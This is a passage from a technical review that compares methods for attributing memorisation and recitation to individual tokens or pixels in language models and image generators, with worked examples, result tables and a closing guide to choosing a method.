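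Another method compares two versions of the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) updates the model in two ways to trace a given output, and then scores each token of a training text by the absolute difference in its log-likelihood between the two updated models:

$$\sigma_t = \big|\log p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_2(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big|$$

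Without the absolute value, the scores would add up to the change in log-likelihood of the whole text. If one token changes by +0.5 and another by −0.4, the text changes by 0.1, but the published scores total 0.9. Once the two models exist, scoring a training text takes only one forward pass through each. The scores describe tokens as prediction targets, so they show which words became easier or harder to predict but not which earlier words caused the change.

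Token scores can also improve the ranking of whole documents. The usual score uses the average loss over a document's tokens, which can hide a short relevant passage. If five tokens in a document of 500 have an influence of 10 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) combines only the highest token scores in each document and reports better attribution. Its benchmark uses invented facts, so the model could only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. The result suggests that averaging memorisation scores over a long text could hide one strongly memorised name.

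### Influence maps for images

Bacha and George use the cosine of the angle between two loss gradients as a similarity score and differentiate it with respect to a training image. They tried influence functions first and gave three reasons for dropping them. Influence functions require an inverse Hessian. Earlier comparisons had found that the cosine did better on basic checks, such as whether the most similar training examples belong to the same class. In their own experiments, influence functions tended to return outliers and images with a high loss, while the cosine returned images that looked like the test image.

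The last reason doesn't apply to memorisation, where the goal is to find atypical images. But the cosine can't measure self-influence, because every image has the maximum score of 1 with itself. The derivative at a maximum is zero, so the map would be blank before any smoothing. The method can show which part of one image influenced another, but it can't replace memorisation attribution.

They tested their maps with an insertion test. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and chose 50 test images at random. For each, they found the 20 held-out images with the most helpful gradients, which gave 1,000 pairs. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each held-out image, set the rest to the dataset average, and trained the network for one step on the result. They measured the change in loss on the test image, then repeated the procedure with random pixels.

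| Pixels kept | Change with top pixels | Change with random pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 | −0.116 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels helped more than random ones at every level below 100%, although the difference at 70% is within the margin of error. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.215 to −0.108. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 1,000 pairs as independent although each test image appears in 20 of them.

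Training on images that kept only the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss more than keeping the top 20% did, and even keeping a random 10% lowered it. An image with 90% of its pixels set to the average is nearly blank, so the training step may mostly have taught the network the label, as training on a blank review would. The comparison with random pixels partly controls for this, since both versions keep the label. But the test measures the effect of one extra training step on images the network had not trained on, so it doesn't show what the network had already memorised.

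Another experiment shows why examining training images can be useful. Bacha and George added a red square to the training photographs of sheep, and the model came to rely on the square. When the model later mistook a sheep without the square for a cow, an ordinary explanation of the test image couldn't highlight the missing square and highlighted the sheep instead, but the map of the most influential training image did highlight the square.

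### Which prompt words trigger a recitation

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examines what triggers a trained model to recite a text, rather than how training shaped the model. It studies GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data, the model correctly reproduced the next 50 tokens for 442 of them.

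They then replaced one token of the opening at a time with a random token and counted how many tokens of the continuation still matched before the first error. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" reduced the match by 45 tokens, although the word was about 20 tokens before the start of the continuation. On average, replacing later tokens had more effect, and memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than other paragraphs.

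This test is easy to interpret because it changes the prompt directly and measures the effect on the output. It takes 50 continuations of 50 tokens for each paragraph, which can be generated in parallel. But the scores of individual words don't sum to their combined effect. If replacing either of two words stops the recitation after five tokens, each scores 45, and their sum of 90 exceeds the 50 tokens in the continuation. If either word alone is enough to keep the recitation going, both score zero. The random replacement also acts as a baseline, so a second draw could give different scores.

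For prompts in general, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the probability of the whole response changes when one token's information is dropped. This measure is finer because the probability of a recitation can fall even if the model still produces every word.

Prompt scores show which tokens the output depends on, but those tokens may not have triggered recall from memory. In a numbered list, for instance, "7" may score highly only because the model is counting and predicts "8" next. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained image-recognition networks to classify the attention patterns of Pythia models while they reproduced training texts. The patterns separated well into texts that the model can largely guess from the opening, texts that it recalls, and texts that it does not reproduce. They conclude that a significant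 share of the reproduced texts are guesses.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that only some tokens of a recited sequence depend causally on the internal states that trigger the recitation. A single score for the whole continuation mixes these tokens with others that the model would have predicted anyway.

Comparing the output with the training data helps to separate the two. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) takes the 20 most probable candidates for each generated token and checks whether their probabilities follow the frequencies of the corresponding phrases in the training corpus. To look for influence from further back, it finds the five input tokens that matter most to the generated token and checks how often they occurred with it in training. This method needs a searchable copy of the corpus,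 which most developers don't release.

### Integrated Gradients on recited text

Integrated Gradients could divide the log-probability of a recited passage among the words of the prompt, but no work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do this. The closest is *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, in which Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) used the method to score connections inside GPT-Neo 125M. They shortened the openings of 4,047 perfectly memorised Wikipedia passages until the model stopped reciting, and paired texts from either side of that point with similar texts that led to different behaviour.

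For each connection, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two texts by a gradient averaged over five points between the texts' embeddings. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance, and found sets with no more than 5% of all connections. Connections that could start a recitation could also keep it going, but others could only keep it going.

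The scores for connections don't add up to the change in output, because a signal passes through many connections in a row and each one gets credit for it. Five integration steps is also very few. But Lasy and colleagues checked the selected connections by swapping signals between the two texts, so their findings don't depend only on the scores.

Their paired texts could provide a baseline for prompt words in models without a trained mask token. If the baseline were a similar text of the same length, the token scores would add up to the difference in output between the two texts. But any word in the same position in both texts would score zero, even if it triggers the recitation. A model trained with masks, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, would avoid this problem.

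Because Integrated Gradients is linear, the log-probability of each recited token could also have its own set of scores. These would show which parts of the recitation depend on the prompt's rare words and which follow from the words just before them.

### Prompt scores in image generators

Image generators can reproduce training images when given certain captions. One such generator, Stable Diffusion, builds an image in many steps. At each step, it makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and amplifies the difference. Wen and colleagues found that this difference tends to be unusually large when the prompt leads to a memorised image. They then summed the size of the difference over the steps and took the gradient of that sum with respect to the prompt's tokens. The tokens with the largest gradients are the likely triggers.

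Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, tried replacing the difference with two other quantities. One estimates the number of independent ways the generated image could vary, which should be small for a memorised image. They used the token scores to choose one to eight tokens and had GPT-4 reword the caption around them. The new images resembled the training images less, and matched the captions better, than when they chose the tokens at random. The new estimate did no better than Wen and colleagues' original quantity.

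This supports using the scores to choose which words to change, but not to measure how much each word contributes, because the gradients don't add up to the total. The scores don't need a separate baseline, although the original quantity has one built in: the estimate without a prompt.

Where in the system one measures a token's importance also matters. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) examines 458 memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A text encoder first turns the prompt into 77 vectors, and short prompts are padded with copies of an end marker. When Kim and No kept only the vectors at the prompt's own words, the images had an average similarity of 0.04 to the originals. When they removed only those vectors, the similarity was 0.42, not far below their memorisation threshold of 0.5.

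The encoder processes text from left to right, so the end marker and its copies carry information from every word before them. A trigger word can therefore determine the image even when the vector at its own position has little effect on it. Kim and No accept that changing such a word before encoding changes the image. Anyone looking for the word to change should therefore take the gradient before the encoder, which is also why memorisation attribution computes gradients back to the word embeddings.

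### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it scores or divides | Do the parts add up? | Baseline | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation attribution | Replacement score, among input tokens | Yes, if the path crosses no jumps | Masked text with the same label | One inverse-Hessian product and 50 double-backward passes |
| Gradient of influence | Sensitivity of influence to each input number | No | None | One inverse-Hessian product and one double-backward pass |
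| Split by position | Influence of a whole text, among positions | Yes | None | Little beyond the influence score |
| Two updated models | Change in a training text's log-likelihood, among target tokens | Only with signs kept | None | Two model updates, then two forward passes per text |
| Cosine map for images | Sensitivity of gradient similarity to each pixel | No | None | 30 to 50 double-backward passes |
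| Replacing prompt tokens | Loss of matching tokens in a recitation | No | Random tokens | One continuation per prompt token |
| Gradient for image prompts | Sensitivity of a memorisation measure to each token | No | None for the gradient | Backpropagation through the measure |
| Integrated Gradients on connections | Preference for the recited token, among internal connections | No | A similar text | Five forward and backward passes per pair |

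Memorisation attribution fits best when the classifier has a trained mask token and the user wants to explain why one training example needed memorising by dividing a total score among its tokens. It also fits better if the user has checked that the removal and replacement scores are close. If they are far apart, the gradient of influence gives a ranking of tokens that doesn't depend on the masked text. Comparing this ranking with the one from memorisation attribution shows how much the baseline matters.

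For a next-token model, the split by position is the better method to try first, provided the user takes it to show relevant passages rather than individual words. Changing words in the prompt and checking the output is a simpler way to prevent a recitation. It also works when the model's training data is secret, whereas every method that scores a training example needs that example.
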